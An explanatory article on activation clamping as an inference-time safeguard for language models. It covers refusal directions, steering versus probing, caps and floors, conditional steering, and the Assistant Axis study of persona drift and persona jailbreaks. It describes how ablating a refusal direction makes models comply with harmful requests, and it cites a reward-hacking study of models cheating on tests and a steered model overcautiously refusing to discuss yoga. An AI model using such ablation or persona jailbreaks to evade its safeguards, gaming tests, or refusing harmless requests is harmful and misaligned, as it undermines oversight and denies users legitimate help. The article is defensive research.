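# Clamping internal activations at inference time as a behavioral safeguard

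## Activations, directions and projections

Activation clamping controls a language model by editing its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally at each step as it generates text. Some behaviors, such as refusing a request or playing a character, seem to depend on how far the activations point in particular directions. A clamp measures this and changes the activations only when the measurement falls outside a range chosen in advance. Researchers have proposed clamping as a safeguard because it needs no retraining and should leave the activations unchanged most of the time.

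### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list, the token's embedding, is its first activation. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it twice. An attention block computes a new list from this token's activation and those of the tokens before it, and adds the result to what is already there. A small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately, then computes and adds another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps like this, with xᵢ for the activation of token i at the start of a layer:

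x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The equations leave out normalization and the encoding of word order. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the activation without overwriting it, which makes editing possible. The running total is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes each layer as "reading" from it and "writing" back to it. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds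 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Every later layer works from the same total, so a change at one point carries through to everything after it. A few lines of code can interrupt the computation at a chosen layer, replace the activation h with an edited version, and let the computation continue. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on aligning models with an organization's values, describes the usual arrangement, in which the code edits the activation at every decoding step, once for each new token, and leaves the weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Deleting the code restores the original model. This is convenient, but it is a drawback for a safeguard because anyone who holds the weights can delete the code too.

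### Directions and projections

Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate all the matrices that interact with it and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is little reason to expect a single number in an activation, such as the 700th, to mean anything by itself. A direction, which is a particular mixture of all the numbers, is a better target for an edit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. This is still a hypothesis, and it fits some behaviors much better than others.

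The most common way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and two harmless requests produced (0, 1) and (2, 1) while two harmful ones produced (3, 5) and (5, 5). The averages are (1, 1) and (4, 5). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), a vector from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives a unit vector in the same direction, v = (0.6, 0.8).

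The projection of an activation h on v is the inner product of the two: multiply matching entries and add up.

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

The harmless average has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the harmful average has a projection of 6.4. A new request with activation (2, 3) has a projection of 3.6, between the two averages. A request with activation (6, 0) also has a projection of 3.6, although the two activations are far apart, because the projection measures how far an activation points along v and discards everything at right angles to v. Whether a clamp acts depends only on this number.

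The number is also meaningful only within the model and layer it came from. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary within a class of texts. They found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.1 and 60 to 80. A threshold of 3.6 might therefore be out of reach in the Llama model but easily crossed in the Gemma model.

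Using difference-in-means in practice involves more choices than the toy example. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each layer and at each of several token positions after the instruction, which gave them one candidate vector per layer and position. They kept the vector that worked best as an edit on separate validation prompts. Removing it should stop the model from refusing, adding it should make the model refuse, and behavior should otherwise change as little as possible.

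In August 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues) introduced activation addition, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another (for example, "Love" minus "Hate") and adds the result to the residual stream as the model writes. That December, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues) averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer showing the target behavior and the other with the opposite answer. This method shifted seven behaviors in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy and refusal, though large multiples of the vector degraded the text. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open chat models, of up to 72 billion parameters, depended on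 a single direction. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two 2025 findings that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing.

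### Reading a direction and writing to it

There are two things one can do with a direction. One can read it, by taking the projection and using it to predict whether a behavior is present; a direction used this way is a probe. Or one can write to it, by moving the activation along it and seeing whether the behavior changes. It is tempting to assume that a direction good for the first is good for the second. Often it isn't. A probe needs only something that goes along with the behavior, and a thing can go along with a behavior without causing it. (Pushing the needle of a barometer does not bring rain.)

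The toy example shows how the best direction for a probe may not be the best one for an edit. Suppose that with more requests, the activations in each class scatter widely from left to right, with a standard deviation of 3, and much less up and down, with a standard deviation of 1. The horizontal coordinate is now less reliable, so the best probe gives it little weight and tilts toward the vertical, about 32 degrees away from the difference-in-means direction. If the scatter is bell-shaped, this probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time, against 96.4% for the difference in means. But an edit along the probe's direction pushes activations almost straight up and leaves out most of the sideways shift between the two averages, which later layers may well depend on.

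Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a series of directions running from a tilted probe of this kind to the plain difference in means, and measured how well each one detected truthfulness and sentiment and how strongly it changed the model's output. They held the disturbance to unrelated text constant across directions. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that changed the output most lay closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected the concept best. The best probes ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96 to 98% of the time. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

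Other experiments show wider gaps between how well a direction detects a concept and how well it steers the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Trained probes and difference-in-means detected concepts about equally well (0.940 and 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but on a steering scale from 0 to 2 the probes scored 0.098 and difference-in-means 0.239. Prompting the model scored 0.894. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference-in-means direction distinguished invented entities from real ones without error, but adding it made the model fabricate more. In the same model, another direction worked for both detection and steering. It distinguished JSON output wrapped in formatting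 marks from plain JSON, and adding it removed the marks every time.

It may be possible to narrow the gap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes that could use only directions that strongly affect the model's later computation. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by 17% in a Llama model and 118% in a Gemma model.

This matters more for clamping than for plain steering, because a clamp ordinarily uses the same vector v to decide whether to act, based on the activation's projection on v, and to edit the activation by moving it along v. A clamp built on a pure probe may act at the right moments but have little effect. One built on the difference in means may push hard enough but at some of the wrong moments, since that vector ranked pairs correctly only 60 to 89% of the time in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. They tested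 added vectors and rotations rather than clamps, so how much this impairs a clamp in practice is an open question. They did try using a probe to pick out questions the model was likely to get wrong and a separate difference-in-means vector to push it toward "I don't know". This kept 65 to 95% of the abstentions on uncertain wrong answers that pushing on every question had added. It also spared a good share of the correct answers in two of the three models, but it met the standard they had set beforehand only in Qwen.

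### Scoring a safeguard

The first thing to measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of a model's answers that a judge labels harmful. When the prompts are jailbreaks (written to get around a model's training), this share is usually called the attack success rate. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), whose clamp holds a model near its default assistant character, tested three models on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a persona likely to comply. Without any safeguard, the models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they got the harmful question alone. These starting rates matter when reading any claimed reduction, because halving an 80% rate still leaves 40% of answers harmful.

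A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on that test, so refusals of harmless requests must be counted separately. Arditi and colleagues ran 100 harmless instructions and searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This search takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words. It also doesn't show whether an answer without those phrases is harmful or even coherent, so they had a second model, Llama Guard 2, classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

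Clamping can also damage the model's other behavior. Lu and colleagues tested for this with four capability benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for arithmetic word problems and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. None of these directly measures refusals of harmless requests, although a model that refused a GSM8k problem would lose the mark. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use 15 measures, including fluency, false refusals and social bias, and score each side effect as a change from the unedited model on the same prompts. This is the right baseline because the unedited model also makes mistakes.

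Most of these studies use another language model to judge harm, because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. Lu and colleagues checked their judge against a person on 200 answers and found 91.6% agreement. That is probably good enough when 70 or 80% of answers are harmful. It is less adequate once a safeguard has brought the rate down to 5%, because the judge's errors could then be as large as the rate itself.

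Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In a check of 270 answers for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 that human experts considered harmful and wrongly flagged about 10. In a check of 500 for *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns a steering safeguard for audio models, the judge missed only 3 unsafe answers but flagged 43 safe ones, apparently because their topic sounded dangerous. A judge like the second would underrate a safeguard that leads a model to discuss a harmful subject harmlessly, as Lu and colleagues' models often did when pushed toward their assistant character.

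Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked models and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The human labelers found only 1,437 of these answers harmful, a little over one in five.

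## Clamping defined, and how it differs from adding and removing

Clamping, adding a vector and removing a direction all move an activation h along some direction v. They differ in how far they move it. Suppose that v is a unit vector and that p = h · v is the projection. Moving h by c along v changes the projection by exactly c, because v · v = 1:

(h + cv) · v = p + c

One can therefore define each edit by the projection p′ that it leaves behind. The edited activation is h + (p′ − p)v, where:

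- a cap with threshold τ has p′ = min(p, τ)
- a floor with threshold τ has p′ = max(p, τ)
- a two-sided clamp with bounds τ₁ < τ₂ has p′ = min(max(p, τ₁), τ₂)
- additive steering with strength s has p′ = p + s
- directional ablation has p′ = 0

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) gives the cap, the floor and addition in this form, and uses them to stop a model from cheating on programming tests.

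Take v = (0.6, 0.8), the direction from the earlier toy example, and two tokens. Token A has the activation (2, 1), so its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Token B has the activation (1, 0) and a projection of 0.6. Each edit does the following to them:

| Edit | Token A | A's projection | Token B | B's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Cap at 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
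| Floor at 1.5 | (2, 1) | 2 | (1.54, 0.72) | 1.5 |
| Two-sided clamp, 1 to 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1 |
| Adding −v | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |

Token A's projection onto v is 0.5 above the cap's threshold, so the cap subtracts 0.5v, or (0.3, 0.4), from A. B's projection is below the threshold, so the cap leaves B unchanged. Adding −v moves both tokens by the same amount, regardless of their projections.

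Addition also sets no upper limit. Subtracting 1 from a projection of 10 leaves 9, still far above 1.5. To guarantee that no projection exceeds 1.5, we would have to know the largest projection in advance and subtract enough to bring it down to 1.5, which would lower every other token's projection by the same amount. Ablation does guarantee this, because it sets every projection to 0, but it also raises negative projections. A token with a projection of −3, which points away from the behavior, would move toward it, whereas a cap at 1.5 would leave that token unchanged.

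The three operations also differ in how they affect the contrast between tokens. A's projection starts 1.4 higher than B's. Adding −v preserves this difference, the cap reduces it to 0.9, and ablation removes it. If a later layer compares tokens along v, it can still do so after addition, but not after ablation.

### "Activation capping" is a floor

Whether a clamp is a cap or a floor depends on which way v points. Reversing v flips the sign of every projection, so a cap at 1.5 along v is the same operation as a floor at −1.5 along −v. The terminology is confusing because "activation capping" has been used for both. Lu and colleagues use a direction that points toward the model's default assistant character, and their "activation capping" is a floor that stops the projection from falling below τ. Meek and colleagues took the term from them, but they use a direction that points toward cheating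 and a cap that stops the projection from rising above τ.

Lu and colleagues write the operation as:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing happens. If it is below τ, the formula adds (τ − p)v. (Replacing min with max gives a cap, as they point out in a footnote.)

The formula reaches τ exactly only if v has length one. If v has length L, the formula changes the inner product by L² times the gap to τ. For instance, the raw difference in means from the earlier example, (3, 4), has length 5, and its inner product with B is 3. A floor at 4 should raise that by 1, but the formula adds all of (3, 4) to B, which gives (4, 4) and an inner product of 28. With a vector of length one half, the formula would close only a quarter of the gap. The Assistant Axis is also a difference between two averages, so anyone who reuses the formula should normalize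 the axis first and measure τ with the normalized version. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) do this for the inference-time floor in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, so it reaches the threshold exactly.

### Repeating, combining and tightening clamps

Running the same clamp twice at one layer has the same effect as running it once, since min(min(p, τ), τ) = min(p, τ), whereas adding −v twice moves both tokens twice as far. Some mistakes, such as code accidentally making the same edit twice, are therefore harmless with a clamp. Clamps along different directions can interfere with each other. After the cap has moved A to (1.7, 0.6), a floor at 2 along the horizontal direction (1, 0) moves it to (2, 0.6), where its projection on v is 1.68, above the cap.

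None of the edits in the table changes the part of an activation perpendicular to v. A's component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 before and after every edit. This only partly protects other concepts, for two reasons. First, other concepts are rarely exactly perpendicular to v, and the edit moves any that overlap with it. Meek and colleagues found that the opposite of their cheating direction pointed partly toward wrapping up the task, so steering away from cheating also made the model more ready to hand in its work. Second, transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard size before each block processes it. The cap shortens A from 2.24 to 1.80, so after rescaling, its perpendicular component is about 24% larger than it would be without the cap. The rescaling effect should usually be small when activations have thousands of dimensions and the edit is modest.

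The effect of a cap depends mostly on the threshold τ. If τ is above every projection the model produces, the cap does nothing. As τ comes down, the cap trims the highest projections. Once τ is below nearly all of them, the cap sets almost every token's projection to τ. For example, a cap at 0.5 moves A to (1.1, −0.2) and B to (0.94, −0.08), which both have a projection of 0.5. When every token has the same projection, later layers get no information from this direction. A cap this low closely resembles ablation to a fixed value. If τ is 0 and every projection is positive, it is exactly directional ablation.

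The fixed value need not be zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a component to zero and setting it to its average over a dataset, as centered ablation does, as different doses of one intervention. It separates doses that keep activations within their normal range from doses that push them outside it. A very low cap, like a badly chosen ablation value, could therefore push activations out of that range. Meek and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the threshold, where a stronger effect comes with a larger footprint.

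Ablation and constant addition have no threshold, so a developer can build either one permanently into a model's weights and biases. A clamp changes its behavior at τ, which no adjustment to the existing matrices can reproduce. It needs its own very small step, in the form of a single extra neuron. That neuron takes the inner product of the activation with v, subtracts τ, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds that multiple of −v to the activation.

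### Why one layer may not be enough

A clamp guarantees a bound only at the point where it acts. If the cap lowers A's projection to 1.5 and the next layer adds 0.7v, the projection rises to 2.2, which is higher than it was before the cap.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that the blocks after an ablation read the edited residual stream but add their outputs to the full stream, so they can write along the removed direction again. The paper is mainly about what happens when training continues with the ablation in place, where the gradient also pushes earlier layers to move the removed information into directions that the edit doesn't change. A frozen model isn't being trained, so it can't learn to avoid a clamp this way, but its later layers still add their usual outputs, some of which may lie along v.

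Later layers may even write more of the clamped direction than usual. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the term self-repair for cases in which later components compensate for the removal of earlier ones, and cites several studies that observed it. In one well-known example, a group of attention heads supplies the name that should complete a sentence. When researchers remove those heads, a backup head takes over, and other heads that normally suppress the name suppress it less. This weaker suppression helps restore the output, but it is hard to call it repair, because those heads are only doing less of what they normally do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises this doubt about self-repair in its subtitle. These experiments removed whole components. A cap that trims a few high projections is a milder disturbance and may provoke less of a reaction.

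Lu and colleagues found that they had to clamp several layers at once to get useful effects. One possible reason is that later layers rebuild what the clamp removed. Another is that the direction changes from layer to layer (they computed a separate axis for each one), so a clamp at one layer bounds only that layer's version. A third is that the layers before a clamp have already used the unclamped value and passed the results into other directions and, through attention, to other tokens. Clamping from an earlier layer would prevent some of this. Clamping several layers is not always necessary, though, since Meek and colleagues reduced cheating considerably by clamping only layer 35 of their model.

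### Conditional steering

Clamping is one of several ways to make an edit depend on what the model is doing. The best-known alternative is conditional activation steering, or CAST. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, noted that adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse everything, and proposed a switch. CAST uses two vectors. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as hate speech, and the behavior vector v represents a response, such as refusal. The edit is:

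h ← h + f · αv

Here α sets the strength, and f is either 1 or 0, depending on how the cosine similarity between h and its projection on c compares with a threshold θ. In this basic form, the similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c, so an activation that points directly away from c scores as high as one that points along it. A search over labeled prompts picks the layer, the value of θ, and whether the score should be above or below it. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse if a prompt looks like adult content or a social stereotype.

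The CAST test runs only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, whether narrowly or by a wide margin, the code adds the same vector at every later token. In the toy example, with −v as the added vector, A and B would both move as in the table's row for addition if the prompt passed, and neither would move if it failed. A clamp checks the activation at each token and moves it only by the amount it exceeds the bound. This difference should matter most when a conversation starts harmlessly and a problem develops partway through an answer, after the CAST test has run.

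A single yes-or-no test also means that one wrong decision affects the whole answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) set up CAST to reduce toxic text in three small models. The best tests that the search found had F1 scores of 70 to 73% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). CAST steered when the score was below the threshold in two models and above it in the third, which suggests that the search was fitting whatever separated the examples. CAST often left the steering off, especially in Gemma 2 2B, where toxicity fell only a little, though capabilities did not suffer. The paper's own method varies the steering strength from token to token, which brings it closer to clamping. As a baseline, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses another related method that rotates an activation within a plane, but only when the activation already points toward the target direction.

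Unlike an ordinary clamp, CAST detects with one vector and edits with another. This is a clear advantage because no single vector has to be both a good probe and a good steering direction. A clamp could do the same by testing the projection on a probe and then moving the activation along v, but the edit would then no longer guarantee a bound on the tested projection.

### A floor on the angle

A projection depends on an activation's length as well as on where it points. Dividing by the length gives the cosine of the angle between the activation and v:

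cos(h, v) = p / ‖h‖

A token can be extreme on one measure but not on the other. Token A has a projection of 2 and a cosine of 0.89. A third token at (6, 0) has a larger projection, 3.6, because it is long, but a smaller cosine, 0.6, because it points well away from v. Capping the projection at 3 would change only the third token, while capping the cosine at 0.8 would change only A. Activations tend to grow longer in a model's late layers, so cosines are easier to compare across layers than projections.

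In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński used a floor on the cosine, which they call the S-cap. They were training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden habits. One model, for example, had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Part of the training pulls the model's activations toward the direction of the habit, and there is a risk that the model will start answering in French when it should be reporting that it does so. The S-cap guards against this with a second direction, s, which runs from acting out an attribute to describing it in coherent English. They found s by difference-in-means over 168 matched pairs of answers. The training loss then includes this penalty, averaged over layers:

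max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

The penalty is zero while the cosine stays above τ and grows as the cosine falls below it. This pushes training toward weights that keep the cosine above τ. The penalty is not strictly a clamp, because it never changes an activation directly and nothing enforces the minimum after training.

They set the threshold τ separately for each layer, using 97 outputs in which the model answered in French and 18 in which it described the habit in English. For each output, they averaged the activations over its tokens and took the cosine with s. They then set τ to the midpoint between the 99th percentile of the French group and the 1st percentile of the English group. The two groups did not overlap at any layer, so a threshold could always separate them. Still, with only 18 English outputs, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest value, and one odd answer could shift it.

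To check whether the thresholds depended on French examples, Kutsyk and Zieliński also derived them from the 168 pairs, which contained no French. The same midpoint rule gave cosine thresholds that differed from the originals by about 0.11 on average. French answers fell from 7 in 500 to 1, but the share of answers that correctly described the habit also fell, from 16.6% to 4.2%. A percentile rule, chosen because it matched the original thresholds more closely, gave 1 French answer and 29.6% correct descriptions. The result may therefore be quite sensitive to the threshold, but some of the spread is probably noise, since small changes to another training setting moved the share of correct descriptions between 2% and 35%.

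They also tried a true clamp with the same direction, this time setting a floor on the projection while the model was writing. The projection is simpler to use than the cosine because moving an activation along s changes its length, so a floor on the cosine would need a different target projection for each token. After they added a strong multiple of the habit's direction, the model answered in French 99.8% of the time. The floor cut this to 1.8%, but only 0.4% of the answers correctly described the habit, compared with 3.6% under gentler steering with no floor. The floor largely prevented the unwanted behavior but did little to produce the wanted one, as one might expect of a bound.

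### When a clamp acts on most tokens

The usual argument for clamping is that it changes only unusual activations. Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the work on the Assistant Axis, describes activation capping as a light-touch intervention that acts only when activations drift beyond a normal range and can "leave most behavior untouched". Whether this is true depends on the threshold. Lu and colleagues got their best results with a floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data, which mixed ordinary assistant answers with role-play. They report that the average assistant answer also lies roughly there. Unless the distribution is lopsided, about half of all ordinary assistant answers have projections below that average, and the floor would raise those too.

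The clamp could edit an even larger share of tokens, because it ran at every token and at eight or more layers. If a quarter of activations fell below the floor at each of eight layers, and the layers were independent, the clamp would edit about 90% of tokens in at least one layer (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.9). The layers share one residual stream and are far from independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but it could easily be more than half.

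A clamp that acts this often is closer to a permanent constraint on how the model runs than to a safeguard for exceptions. That isn't necessarily bad. A token just below the floor moves only slightly, so a clamp can edit most tokens and still change most of them very little. Unlike addition, it also leaves tokens on the safe side of the bound unchanged. The larger concern, as with the low cap at 0.5, is that so many tokens end up at the same value that variation the model may have been using disappears.

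Neither the number of edited tokens nor the size of a typical edit is therefore enough on its own to tell how intrusive a clamp is. Meek and colleagues average the size of the edit over all tokens, counting an untouched token as zero, and scale the result by how much activations normally vary. This is a sensible summary, but it gives the same score to a clamp that moves one token in a hundred by ten units and one that moves ten in a hundred by one unit. Rare, large edits could have quite different side effects from frequent, small ones. It would help if studies reported both the share of tokens edited and the size of the edits, measured on ordinary text. Without those figures, a claim that clamping preserves a model's abilities has to rest on tests of those abilities.

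## Keeping a model in its assistant character

The main test of a clamp on ordinary chat is the Assistant Axis study, which Lu and colleagues released in January 2026 and presented that year at the machine-learning conference ICML. The study starts from the idea that a chat model can play many characters. Pre-training teaches a model to continue a story, a forum post or a legal brief in its writer's voice. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. The other characters remain available, and a user can bring them out deliberately or by accident. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that measures how far it has moved from its assistant character, and then kept the projection onto that direction from falling below a set minimum.

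### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models with public weights. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to play it. They wrote 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is answering, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 responses in the default character by asking the same questions with four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and with no system prompt.

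Models don't always play along, so a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the role responses into three groups. In some, the model took on the role completely and never mentioned being an AI. In others it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes, and in the rest it refused or ignored the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining responses, which gave each role one vector for full role-playing and one for partial role-playing, provided that at least ten responses qualified. The axis uses only the full role-playing vectors:

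axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

This is a difference in means, computed separately at every layer. Averaging within each role first gives every role equal weight, whether 10 or all 1,200 of its responses passed the judge.

The formula guarantees that the average default response has a higher projection on the axis than the average role. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies, in order from most to least, gives better evidence that the axis is a natural one. Lu and colleagues applied it to the role vectors without including the default responses. The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans toward one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. When they projected the default assistant onto this component, it landed 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the next nine components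 it landed somewhere in the middle. So the largest difference among the characters a model can play is roughly how much they resemble the assistant. This component is similar in all three models and already exists in the one pre-trained model they checked for it.

The components of this "persona space" together account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflects the topic and sentence structure of each response. This is mildly encouraging for clamping, because it suggests that a clamp can constrain the character without altering most of the model's computation.

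### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift, a term older than the Assistant Axis, is a gradual move away from the character a developer intended. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The character came from a system prompt, and Li and colleagues attributed the drift to the model paying less attention to that prompt as the conversation grew. Lu and colleagues found that a model can also drift from its default character when there is no system prompt.

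Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Each subject had 100 conversations, built from five invented users with 20 topics each. One user was a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, who writes late at night when no therapist is available. At each turn, they averaged the activations across conversations and projected the average onto the axis.

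Coding conversations stayed within the assistant's usual range. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations ended much further from the assistant character, in every model and with every simulated user. Llama drifted most in the philosophical ones.

To find out which messages were responsible, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, and used regression to predict where the model's next response would fall on the axis. The message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Its responses tended to fall further from that end when users pressed it to reflect on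 itself ("You're still hedging"), demanded to know what its experience feels like, asked for a specific authorial voice, or confided something painful.

This result suggests that "drift" is mainly a response to the user's latest message rather than a movement that builds up over the conversation. The model stays far from the assistant character because the user keeps sending the kind of message that moves the model away from it. The same regression explained only 10% of the *change* in position from one response to the next. One reason is that the change also depends on the previous message, which the regression did not include.

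Two things limit what we can conclude from this. The simulated user writes each message in reply to the model, so the latest message reflects some of the conversation's history. The regression also seems to have pooled all four subjects, and if it did, part of its success may come from distinguishing a coding question from a confession.

Fifteen turns is also short compared with current use. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long agentic coding sessions, including a Claude Code session of 1,242 turns. It stopped the session at 12 points, asked 25 probe questions at each, and had a judge score from 0 to 3 how much the answers sounded like an assistant. Drift was common across the 23 models but varied widely, with average gaps from −0.15 to 0.83 points. The scores measure the text, so some of the shift could be a harmless change of tone after hours of terse technical work. Still, the finding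 that coding keeps a model in character may hold only for short chats.

### Does drift lead to harmful answers?

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harm, since a model that talks like a ghost may be useless without being dangerous. They built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions, for example about running a ransomware attack. They compared the projection during the first response with the share of harmful answers in the second turn, across 2,750 different openings.

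Openings further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52 in size, depending on the model). Squaring these figures shows that 15 to 27% of the variation in harmfulness is associated with position. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the role. For example, "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

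The axis therefore measures distance from the assistant character, not harm. A floor on the projection will pull back an angel persona as strongly as a demon persona with the same projection. This may be acceptable for a safeguard, since the region near the assistant does seem to be safe, but it can also interfere with harmless requests. A novelist's request for a bitter narrator, for example, reliably lowers the projection.

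The correlation also doesn't show that the low projection causes the bad answer. The demon prompt is still in the conversation when the harmful question arrives, so it could be causing both. Steering can test the projection's effect separately because it changes the projection without changing the prompt. Lu and colleagues steered all three models away from the assistant by adding multiples of the axis at a middle layer, and the models became more likely to fully adopt a role. When asked its name while acting as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and its developer's, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a programmer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

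Steering toward the assistant sharply reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because steering usually redirected the answer instead. When a jailbreak cast Qwen as a hacker and asked how to evade detection on unsecured systems, the steered model recommended encryption, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. This answer was harmless mostly because it addressed a different question. Steering away from the assistant raised the jailbreak rate only a little, perhaps because the jailbreaks alone already had most of that effect.

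These experiments are reasonable evidence that the direction has some causal influence on harmful compliance. But they used additive steering, which applies a constant push to the activations, and Anthropic says it developed a clamp because such a push could harm the model's capabilities.

### Choosing the threshold and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the floor's threshold using the responses they had already generated, 912,000 per model. That number is close to the total for the 275 roles plus a parallel set of responses displaying 240 character traits, such as "calm" or "flippant", so default answers must have been a very small part of it. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the responses' projections as thresholds and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. They add that the average assistant response lies at about the same value,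 so the floor prevents any token from being less assistant-like than a typical assistant response.

There is a puzzle in this, and it matters to anyone who wants to copy the method. The axis points toward the assistant, so the average assistant response should have a higher projection than most role-playing ones. It should lie well above the 25th percentile of a collection made up largely of role-play. The likely explanation is that the percentiles count from the assistant end. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues call the 1st percentile a stricter setting than the 25th, which is true of a floor only if the 1st percentile is the *most* assistant-like value. On this reading, three quarters of the calibration responses fall below the floor, where a plain reading of "25th percentile" would suggest one quarter. Somebody who put the floor at the ordinary 25th percentile would get a much weaker clamp.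 (The code that Lu and colleagues released comes with ready-made settings for Qwen and Llama, which avoids the problem for those two models.)

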